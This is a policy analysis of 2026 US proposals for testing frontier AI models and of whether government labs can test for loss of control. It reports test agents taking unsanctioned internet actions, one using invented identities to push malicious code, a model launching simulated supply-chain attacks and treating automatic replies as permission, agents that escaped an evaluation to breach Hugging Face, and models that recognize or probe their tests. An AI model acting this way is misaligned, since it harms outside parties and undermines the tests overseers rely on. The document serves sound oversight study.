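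In the earlier worked example, the company received its bad test report on day 230 and released the model on day 235. If the evaluator had concluded on day 230 that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act would have required the evaluator to tell the Secretary by day 233. A provisional order issued on day 233 could have blocked the release until day 278. But the evaluator might not have referred the case, because two attempts to switch off monitoring do not by themselves show that 50 people might die.

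The startup that retrained an open-weight model would avoid the audits because it had not spent $1 billion on AI. It might still have to publish a report on its model and disclose incidents. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the law would not cover a small model that turned out to be dangerous unless Congress amended it.

Outside groups liked the bill better than the draft. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside auditing of AI companies, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

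On November 19 Trahan released the outline of a rewrite. It would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, but the federal law would override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A state could then presumably require stricter tests for loss of control than Congress did. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The reported change concerns preemption, so it is unclear whether she also intends to change the definition of an incident or restore a role for CAISI.

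### The Senate talks

In September 2026 Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, were negotiating a plan that would expand government testing. Under the plan, the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a developer was meeting a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Secretary could also send government auditors to test a company's products, Reuters reported.

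This plan comes closer than the others for Commerce to making CAISI's testing compulsory. CAISI employs the department's AI safety researchers, so it would be the obvious source of auditors. They would not need a company's consent or have to rely on a private evaluator the company pays.

The duty of care could also cover loss of control without defining it. If other developers routinely checked whether their agents resisted shutdown, a company that skipped the check would have trouble arguing that its precautions were reasonable. But Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean, and a vague duty gives companies little guidance before something goes wrong.

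The negotiators were also discussing limits on state laws and a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a release. They did not disclose which risks would justify blocking one. Klobuchar spoke of "the greatest risks posed by AI models" and wanted developers to work with government experts to test them. Even an agreement would have been hard to enact, because President Trump said existing powers were sufficient and suggested he would not sign new rules.

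No agreed text seems to have become public by early December. In October Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She had contributed to the talks, so her separate plan may mean they had stalled, or she may have intended it as an opening position for the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won a 56–44 Senate majority in November. In January, Thune will therefore lose control of the Senate's schedule, and Cruz will lose control of the committee's agenda.

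### Anthropic's draft bill

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, one of the companies that would be regulated, gave members of Congress its own draft bill. Under the draft, developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review them regularly, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

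The government could block a model only if it could foresee a disaster in the near future, as Baker Botts explains. The expected harm would have to be over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

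These thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but the House bill lets the Secretary issue an order and defend it afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the model stays in use until a judge rules. A judge is a useful check on a secretary who wants to punish a company for political reasons. But the delay matters more for loss of control than for most product risks, because a model that has begun copying itself may be much harder to contain a few days later.

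The draft serves some of Anthropic's interests. It would make suspending a model difficult, bar every other federal agency from doing so, and override some state laws. The bar on other agencies would conflict with the Homeland Security shutdown power that Lieu and Moran propose. The draft would also burden Anthropic with duties, including outside reviews, and it treats a model's escape as a danger separate from hacking and weapons. Anthropic's support makes it harder for other developers to argue that such duties are unworkable, but it is not evidence that the thresholds are low enough.

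Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Commerce could still use the power, because the test is future risk rather than past harm, but it would have to show a judge how an escape that had so far done little damage could plausibly become a disaster.

### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want a new civilian department with a much stronger mandate. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). It would also pause the development of advanced AI.

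The bill's supporters could argue that testing comes too late if a capable enough system can deceive the testers. A ban on dangerous traits would stop companies earlier, and a new department would have no duty to promote the industry. Sanders justified the bill by calling AI an existential threat to humanity.

The main objection is that the ban would cover systems already in use. Del Schlangen explains in Reason that it applies to any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess or fund such a system, and criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations. Schlangen points out that the sponsors themselves describe current models as able to automate research and to hack into computers, which is also a listed trait.

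This is a persuasive reading of the definitions. The sponsors might accept the result because they want a pause anyway, but the bill's title suggests a ban on future machines, not products people use now. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better ones. Such a bill would need to define that process, which Schlangen says the present bill does not do.

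Enforcing the ban would also require testing systems for forbidden traits, since companies facing criminal penalties would have a strong reason to hide them. The new department would therefore need testers much like CAISI's, and would probably have to recruit some from CAISI.

### Objections to Commerce

The most serious objection to the Commerce Department is its duty to promote American business. Commerce already restricts sales for security reasons, through a bureau that licenses exports of advanced chips. But that record is not entirely reassuring, since Lau and colleagues reported that members of both parties were criticizing the administration's policing of chip sales to China.

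The FRONTIER Act would reduce the conflict by separating roles. Evaluators would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report on their independence every year. But developers would choose and pay their evaluators, much as companies pay their financial auditors, and an evaluator known for being strict might lose customers. Using government auditors, as discussed in the Senate talks, would avoid that problem, but the auditors would still work under a secretary whose department promotes the industry. Congress could protect them further by giving their head a fixed term, as it does for some other officials.

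Commerce is also vulnerable to changes of administration, as when a secretary rewrote the AI Safety Institute's mission by announcement. A statute would make such changes harder. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy will last only if both parties write it. Still, a law can keep an office open without ensuring that it acts. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and nothing in the sponsors' summary would require the Secretary to issue an emergency order. Energy has the same weakness, because its secretary also serves the president.

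The House bill has a partial remedy that the Risk Evaluation Act lacks. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and sue developers that broke the reporting rules, even if the federal government did nothing. But a state could not sue while the US Attorney General had a case pending over the same violations, so an administration friendly to a company could file a weak case first and settle it cheaply.

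Commerce can do less classified work than Energy because it has fewer secure buildings and no weapons designers. It can get some of the capacity it lacks through CAISI's interagency group, which includes Energy, and through the shared testbeds that both the June draft and the Future of AI Innovation Act would create. Testers at a weapons laboratory could check whether a model revealed nuclear secrets while CAISI examined how it behaved when told to shut down.

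An agency may also need less space for secure storage if it does not hold the models. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require their yearly auditors to work on company premises and forbid them to copy material. This protects the weights from theft at a government site, but it also makes it easier for the company to watch the audit. It would be difficult on those terms to retrain a model to remove its refusals or to search its internal workings for signs of concealment. Commerce would still need its own secure computers, or regular access to Energy's, for the most intrusive tests.

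## The case against compulsory federal testing

The most powerful opponent of compulsory testing is the Trump administration. It argues that binding rules would slow American developers and help China, and it has built a voluntary system in which security agencies do much of the work. The Risk Evaluation Act has attracted few detailed objections, perhaps because it had still not received a vote a year after its introduction. Dean Ball and Patrick Coyle criticized it early on, but no trade group or law firm seems to have published a full case against it. Most of the arguments therefore concern compulsory rules in general, and some apply to this bill better than others do.

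### Delay, cost and China

When the senators introduced their bill, the White House was already warning that regulation could hurt innovation and competition with China, Axios reported. In May 2026 the administration drafted an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with certain advanced models before their public release. Trump cancelled the signing over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web. The version he signed on June 2 is voluntary and allows up to 30 days. Its opening section attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

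Delaying a model's release for testing can be expensive. If a new model would add 10% to OpenAI's revenue of roughly $109 million a day, a 30-day wait would cost about $330 million in sales and a 90-day wait about $980 million. A rival that released its own model in the meantime might also keep some of the customers it gained.

Trump's main concern is that the rival could be Chinese. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, made the same argument in October when Trump put him in charge of AI policy. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in an interview quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He reasoned that the leading country can better handle the risks, particularly those from adversaries.

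The argument for preserving an American lead in AI is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A lead gives American agencies time to repair software before a foreign hacker with a similar model finds the weaknesses. It helps much less if an American model escapes its own developer, and a developer in a race has less time to check for that risk. Still, if American companies slowed down and a less careful foreign developer took the lead, the chance of an escape somewhere in the world might rise.

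The objection also applies more to a licensing law than to the Risk Evaluation Act, which has no waiting period. A company would still have to pay lawyers, transfer files securely and lend staff to the testers. This would be a far greater burden for the startup that retrained an open-weight model than for OpenAI.

Senator Hawley answered in his office's release that the technology's risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported" as companies develop new generations of it. On this view, leaving the companies alone has drawbacks too, even if nobody can yet quantify them. Neither senator seems to have replied publicly to the argument about China.

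### Model weights in a government store

A testing program that collects model weights creates a target for theft. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares neutral briefings for Congress, raised a similar danger in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It wrote that sensitive details of models and data on cyber threats could accumulate in federal systems under the voluntary order. The danger would be greater under the Risk Evaluation Act, because the Energy Department could demand the weights and training data of every covered developer.

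Keeping copies of several developers' models at one government site could make it more likely that all of them are stolen at once, even if the site were more secure than any of the developers. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance per year of having their model's weights stolen, independently of one another, and a government site holding copies of all five models has a 1% chance. Adding the site would raise the chance of all five models being stolen in the same year from about 3 in a billion to about 1 in 100.

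The sponsors respond to this concern in the bill by calling for a "secure" program, and the Energy Department's experience with nuclear secrets makes that somewhat credible. But the bill has no rules on protecting the weights. The administration's order is more careful, making government access to a model subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and to safeguards against dishonest insiders. Congress could copy that language into the bill. It could also require testers to delete each model's weights when they finish, so that the government never holds many models at once.

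### A threshold that ages and a program that grows

The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a fixed threshold that can go out of date in two ways. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model in three years with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, so a dangerous model could fall outside the law. Cheaper chips would also let more companies cross the threshold with systems that had become ordinary, and the law could then burden developers of harmless models.

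The sponsors answer that the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it, so an update could take years. The executive order avoids the problem by measuring what a model can do, but this has drawbacks too. The government can test capabilities only once a model exists, whereas a developer can estimate its computation before training begins. The order's benchmark is also classified, so a company can't work out from its own records whether a model is covered. And many developers have to count operations anyway because the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois use computation thresholds, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

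Opponents also fear that a data-gathering program would turn into a licensing system. Some of the bill's supporters also expect it to lead to more than data gathering. MIRI welcomed the bill as "a domestic institutional foundation which can support effective governance".

The sponsors can reply that licensing would need another vote in Congress, though their bill clearly keeps the option open. The executive order rules it out by stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Hawley and Blumenthal could add a similar sentence to their bill without weakening the duty to take part in testing. Their response to that proposal would show how much of the disagreement is about testing itself rather than what might follow.

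### The voluntary system under Executive Order 14409

The order gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to set up the system, with Defense acting through the NSA and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department (through the director of NIST). The order does not name the Department of Energy, though the three departments may coordinate with others.

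The system applies to "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define. The agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses that threshold. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

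A participating developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. Under the order, the period ends when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does, although press accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release.

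Thirty days may be enough for a set of hacking tests, but a thorough search for scheming could take longer. In the earlier example, an examination that used 1% as much computation as the model's training occupied a government supercomputer for about 35 days.

The order does not mention loss of control, scheming or misalignment. A model that deceived its developers but had only moderate hacking skills could fall below the order's threshold, and the government would have no reason under the order to examine it. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers, wording that fits a human criminal much better than an AI agent that starts an attack nobody asked for.

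The agencies may be testing for more than this, but the White House kept the framework's contents secret. In early August it planned to discuss the framework with companies, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it. CBS News added in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or reveal who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

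### What the June memorandum adds

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) three days after the order. Most of it is about speeding up military and intelligence use of AI, but it gives the Department of Energy the role that the order left out. Energy, Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA had until October 3 to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, help with vetting employees and better protection for data centers. The stated aim is to protect American AI from outsiders, including rivals who copy a model by training another on its answers, so the exercises may concentrate on theft.

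The memorandum also provides for a test range for national-security uses of AI, if Congress funds it. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard testing methods by October 3 as well, and the White House may publish them where appropriate.

These plans come closer to addressing loss of control than the order does, because the AI systems that security agencies use must be "controllable". The memorandum defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A system that hid its actions from its monitors or resisted correction would clearly fail. But the requirement protects the government as a customer, so it does not apply to models that companies sell only to the public or use only internally. The agencies' tests could still reveal something about the versions everyone else uses, because the agencies want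 the most advanced commercial models.

The government can also put pressure on its suppliers without a new law. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. A supplier that refused to let an agency test whether its model was controllable could therefore lose its contracts. This pressure does not apply to companies without government contracts.

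One of the memorandum's policies conflicts somewhat with the AI Kill Switch Act. The policy prohibits companies from being able to disable a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, while the bill would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. The two are compatible if the government orders the shutdown. But a company's engineers who saw a military system misbehaving would need approval before they could switch it off.

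### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Aktuálně.cz's *Experti varují před AI, Trump brzdit nechce* (2026), a Czech report based on Reuters, says the companies promised internal controls to monitor what their AI systems can do, teams to run those controls, an independent committee to oversee the teams, and cooperation with outside auditors. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the companies that signed.

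Five days later Trump named Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The name refers to AI in general, because the president had just ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and has no background in technology. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

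The force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15 and has 120 days from then, until February 12, 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. The current Congress will have ended by then. The force also decided at the meeting to commission a report from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which sounds much like loss of control. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

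Its first case concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. That week its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action", and Michael began work on a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. Stan mentions no penalty for a company that doesn't report.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. He knows a similar arrangement from finance, where brokers have a self-regulatory organization that can fine and expel them. That organization has power because federal law requires most brokers to join it and the SEC to supervise it. Without such a law, an AI body could do no more than expel a company, which could then keep operating.

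The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5 to work with Clayton's, but none of its stated work is aimed at models that misbehave on their own. Its main target is misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters, and it will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

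CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that members of the force met the six companies on December 3 and set deadlines for the accord. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls that "monitor the alignment of models" and keep them from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

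On paper, this covers loss of control better than the executive order does. Checks on whether a model enters systems it was not supposed to access would address the kind of behavior OpenAI's agents showed in July. But each company would choose and pay its own auditor, and the White House statement, as CNA summarized it, does not require anyone to send the findings to the government or publish them.

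### Compulsion, permanence and reports to Congress

The administration has given the NSA, Homeland Security, Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence a part in AI oversight without a new statute. It quickly finished its testing framework, about two months after the order. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order. Opponents of a compulsory law can fairly argue that friendly companies may share more than the law would require, while a company that faces fines might hand over only what its lawyers say it must.

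The drawback is that any company can decline. The Congressional Research Service listed three ways the order could miss dangerous models: major developers might not take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, so the executive branch can sometimes compel a company under existing powers. But without a law that sets out when it may do so, companies can't predict its decisions, and Congress has little to judge them against. A statute could limit the government as well as the companies. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

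Executive action is also easy to undo. President Biden signed a broad order on AI safety on October 30, 2023, and Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. The June memorandum likewise replaced a Biden memorandum on the same subject. Trump or the next president could cancel the present arrangements just as quickly.

Neither the order nor the memorandum requires reports to Congress. Under the order, the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and most of the memorandum's plans go to White House officials. Members of Congress can ask for briefings, but they have no regular source of test data, which the Risk Evaluation Act would give them. Neither the order nor the Act provides new money, so the agencies would have to pay for the work under either one from existing budgets.

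Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, argued in a joint article that the order is insufficient and that lasting rules need an act of Congress, according to Mondaq. Obernolte belongs to Trump's party. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", as quoted in California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but also criticized it.

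The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes fixing the order while keeping it voluntary. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets and applies the standard, and that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners, even though these companies get early access to the most advanced models.

Liu would bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models before the government decides. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money, which makes them more independent than the auditors the companies will hire under the accord. Nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories have the same legal status, so they could assess models too. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.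 Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources but expects this to be manageable. But her plan keeps the order's focus on hacking, so the assessors would check how well a model can break into a computer, not whether it would do so unprompted.

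## Whether weapons laboratories can test for loss of control

The Department of Energy's laboratories have worked with AI developers since 2024, but their published work concerns nuclear misuse and the security and reliability of AI in power systems. None of it appears to test whether a model would, unprompted, deceive its operators or escape from them, though the laboratories' classified work may go further. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests, and its results from July to December 2026 give a good idea of what the laboratories would have to learn to do.

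### What the laboratories have tested

NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024. NNSA's experts wanted to know whether people could abuse the model for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was misuse testing, since the danger came from the user.

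NNSA and the laboratories then helped Anthropic build a classifier, which also guards against misuse. The program sorts nuclear-related conversations into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and began using the classifier on real conversations with Claude. NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators and checked the classifier's judgments on artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

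Lawrence Livermore has built two testbeds for AI in the energy sector. The first, Mjölnir, opened in April 2026 and tests the security of AI models. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), utilities and their suppliers upload a model and attack it to see whether an adversary could make it misbehave or leak data.

The second, Stormbreaker, followed in July and comes closer to what loss-of-control testing needs. It tests language models and AI agents in simulated work on power systems. Users can change one part of the setup, such as the agent's instructions or tools, and measure the effect, or make a task harder until the agent fails, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). A tester could use the same design to look for scheming by comparing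 an agent's behavior with and without visible monitoring. The department's stated purpose for Stormbreaker, however, is to measure how reliable AI systems are and how well they could help defenders or attackers.

The laboratories' part in TRAINS, the interagency testing group that CAISI convenes, is harder to assess because no public account seems to describe what they have tested for the group. CAISI's own work with OpenAI in 2025 covered hacking, chemical and biological risks, and product security, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI's team found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, in an attack that worked about half the time. Control of the agent would have passed from the user to a human attacker, so this was again a security test.

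The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes work with other agencies on the risks that AI poses to public safety, the economy and society. That description is broad enough to include loss of control, along with almost any other risk.

The NNSA laboratories have some experience running commercial models on their own machines. AI News reported that OpenAI has put reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three weapons laboratories. A program that had to examine model weights would need that skill, though using a model for research is different from investigating the model itself.

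### AISI's runs of July 2026

Britain's AISI has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, while CAISI was to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Despite this funding, AISI lost track of its own test subjects for three days.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network, working alone over many steps. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking in the public versions.

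In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

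The agents deceived others without being instructed to, and according to AISI they did so to complete the task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, which may have pushed it to look out of bounds for one. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, pointed out that the task named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. The boundary was therefore fairly clear for the simulated network but much less so for the internet.

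The agents' behavior easily meets the Risk Evaluation Act's definition of loss of control, under which operating beyond the intended scope is enough. It fits the ordinary meaning less well, because AISI could stop the agents and did so within an hour of noticing. However, an operator can't readily stop an agent it doesn't know has gone out of bounds, and AISI had no system for watching the runs as they happened. The behavior began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

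AISI has since begun to restrict internet access more tightly, build real-time monitoring and check that each task has a permitted solution. These are the practical skills needed for loss-of-control testing, and AISI learned some of them only after something went wrong.

### How much 122 runs can prove

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that average conceals large differences between models. The breakdown below follows from AISI's counts.

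| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned internet actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The zero for the five other models does not rule out a low but nonzero rate. If an event has probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate consistent with seeing no events at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n*. For 44 runs, that is almost 7%.

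Even if the agent had stayed in bounds in all 122 runs, its true rate of going out of bounds could still have been about 2.5%. At that rate, if companies ran such an agent 10,000 times a day in similar conditions, it would go out of bounds about 250 times a day.

Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that in a harder AISI test in December, the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours. At those figures, 3,000 runs of one model in one scenario would cost about $500,000, or 5% of CAISI's budget for the year, and would take a month with 64 copies of the test running at once.

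The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. The July runs weren't entirely independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The 10 runs are therefore weaker statistical evidence than 10 separate decisions to break the rules would be.

### The September report on GPT-6 Astra

AISI next looked for the same behavior in a simulation. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed OpenAI's models in imaginary hacking contests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Other language models generated the computers' responses and the replies of any people the agent contacted, so the agent could not reach any real system. The researchers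 ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with the cyber classifiers off.

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, the last stage, in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Some runs ended before the agent had finished, so the rates might have been higher with more time. But AISI had designed the scenarios to provoke this behavior, so the rates are not estimates of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

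The researchers also tested whether unclear instructions were to blame. They took the 10 scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of bounds and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, which suggests that AISI's vague instructions in July mattered a good deal. The remaining attacks are more worrying, because misunderstanding is a weaker excuse when the rule is explicit.

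Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs in those 10 scenarios. The same automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgment, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Astra sometimes noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A tester has to decide whether the model was obeying a badly chosen message or looking for an excuse, and AISI could examine this only because it had access to the model's full reasoning.

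OpenAI reported a more favorable result from its own test, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be correct, since routine coding puts a model under less pressure than a hacking contest it is failing. But an agency that ran only one of these tests would misjudge which model is safer in the other setting. Choosing which situations to test is therefore a large part of the work, and knowledge of nuclear physics helps little with that.

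### When a system recognizes the test

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose a model never goes out of bounds when it recognizes a test, but does so in 5% of runs otherwise. If it recognizes the test 90% of the time, the expected rate in the test is 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%, a tenth of the real rate. The chance that 122 test runs produce no incident is then 0.995^122, or about 54%.

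More runs wouldn't solve this problem. A very large test would measure the 0.5% accurately but give no information about the 5%, so a clean result offers only limited reassurance. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four advanced models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no instance.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra sometimes justified an attack by reasoning that its target was simulated, so the September figures may overstate what it would do to real people. Souly, Fronsdal and their coauthors consider this possible but still find the behavior concerning, because Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its doubts were also mistaken, as when it called a 64-character code fake because it supposedly had only 63 characters.

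Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed environments for testing AI systems) had worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of its research history, even though AISI had taken countermeasures.

A secure government laboratory might make the problem worse, because an agent running on unfamiliar machines with no internet access has good reason to suspect a test. The laboratory could simulate the outside world, as AISI did in September, but Astra found real mistakes in that simulation even after AISI had tried to make it more realistic.

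### The Hugging Face breach and the need for containment

Earlier in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal hacking evaluations, according to Help Net Security.

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told his staff to remember the attack as "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Hugging Face had trouble analyzing the attack with American models because of their safeguards, so it turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A government testing program would likewise need models that will examine attack code.

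Anthropic's own evaluations had a simpler fault. Anthropic found that in four incidents, a configuration error had connected Claude models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. OpenAI's agents thus reached real systems by breaking out, Anthropic's through a connection that nobody knew about, and AISI's through one provided on purpose.

Computers with no physical connection to public networks would probably have prevented all of these incidents. Weapons laboratories already keep such computers for classified work, and the laboratories are used to guarding against insiders who look for ways around the rules. This is the strongest reason to think their experience is relevant. It applies more to loss-of-control tests than to tests of dangerous knowledge, because answering questions about uranium doesn't involve a model breaking out of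 the computer it runs on.

However, an isolated facility needs the model's weights. In September AISI accessed Astra through an endpoint, a connection to a model running elsewhere. A disconnected machine can't use an endpoint. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy demand the weights, while under a voluntary program each company would have to agree to hand them over. Handing over the weights would allow safer containment but increase the risk of theft.

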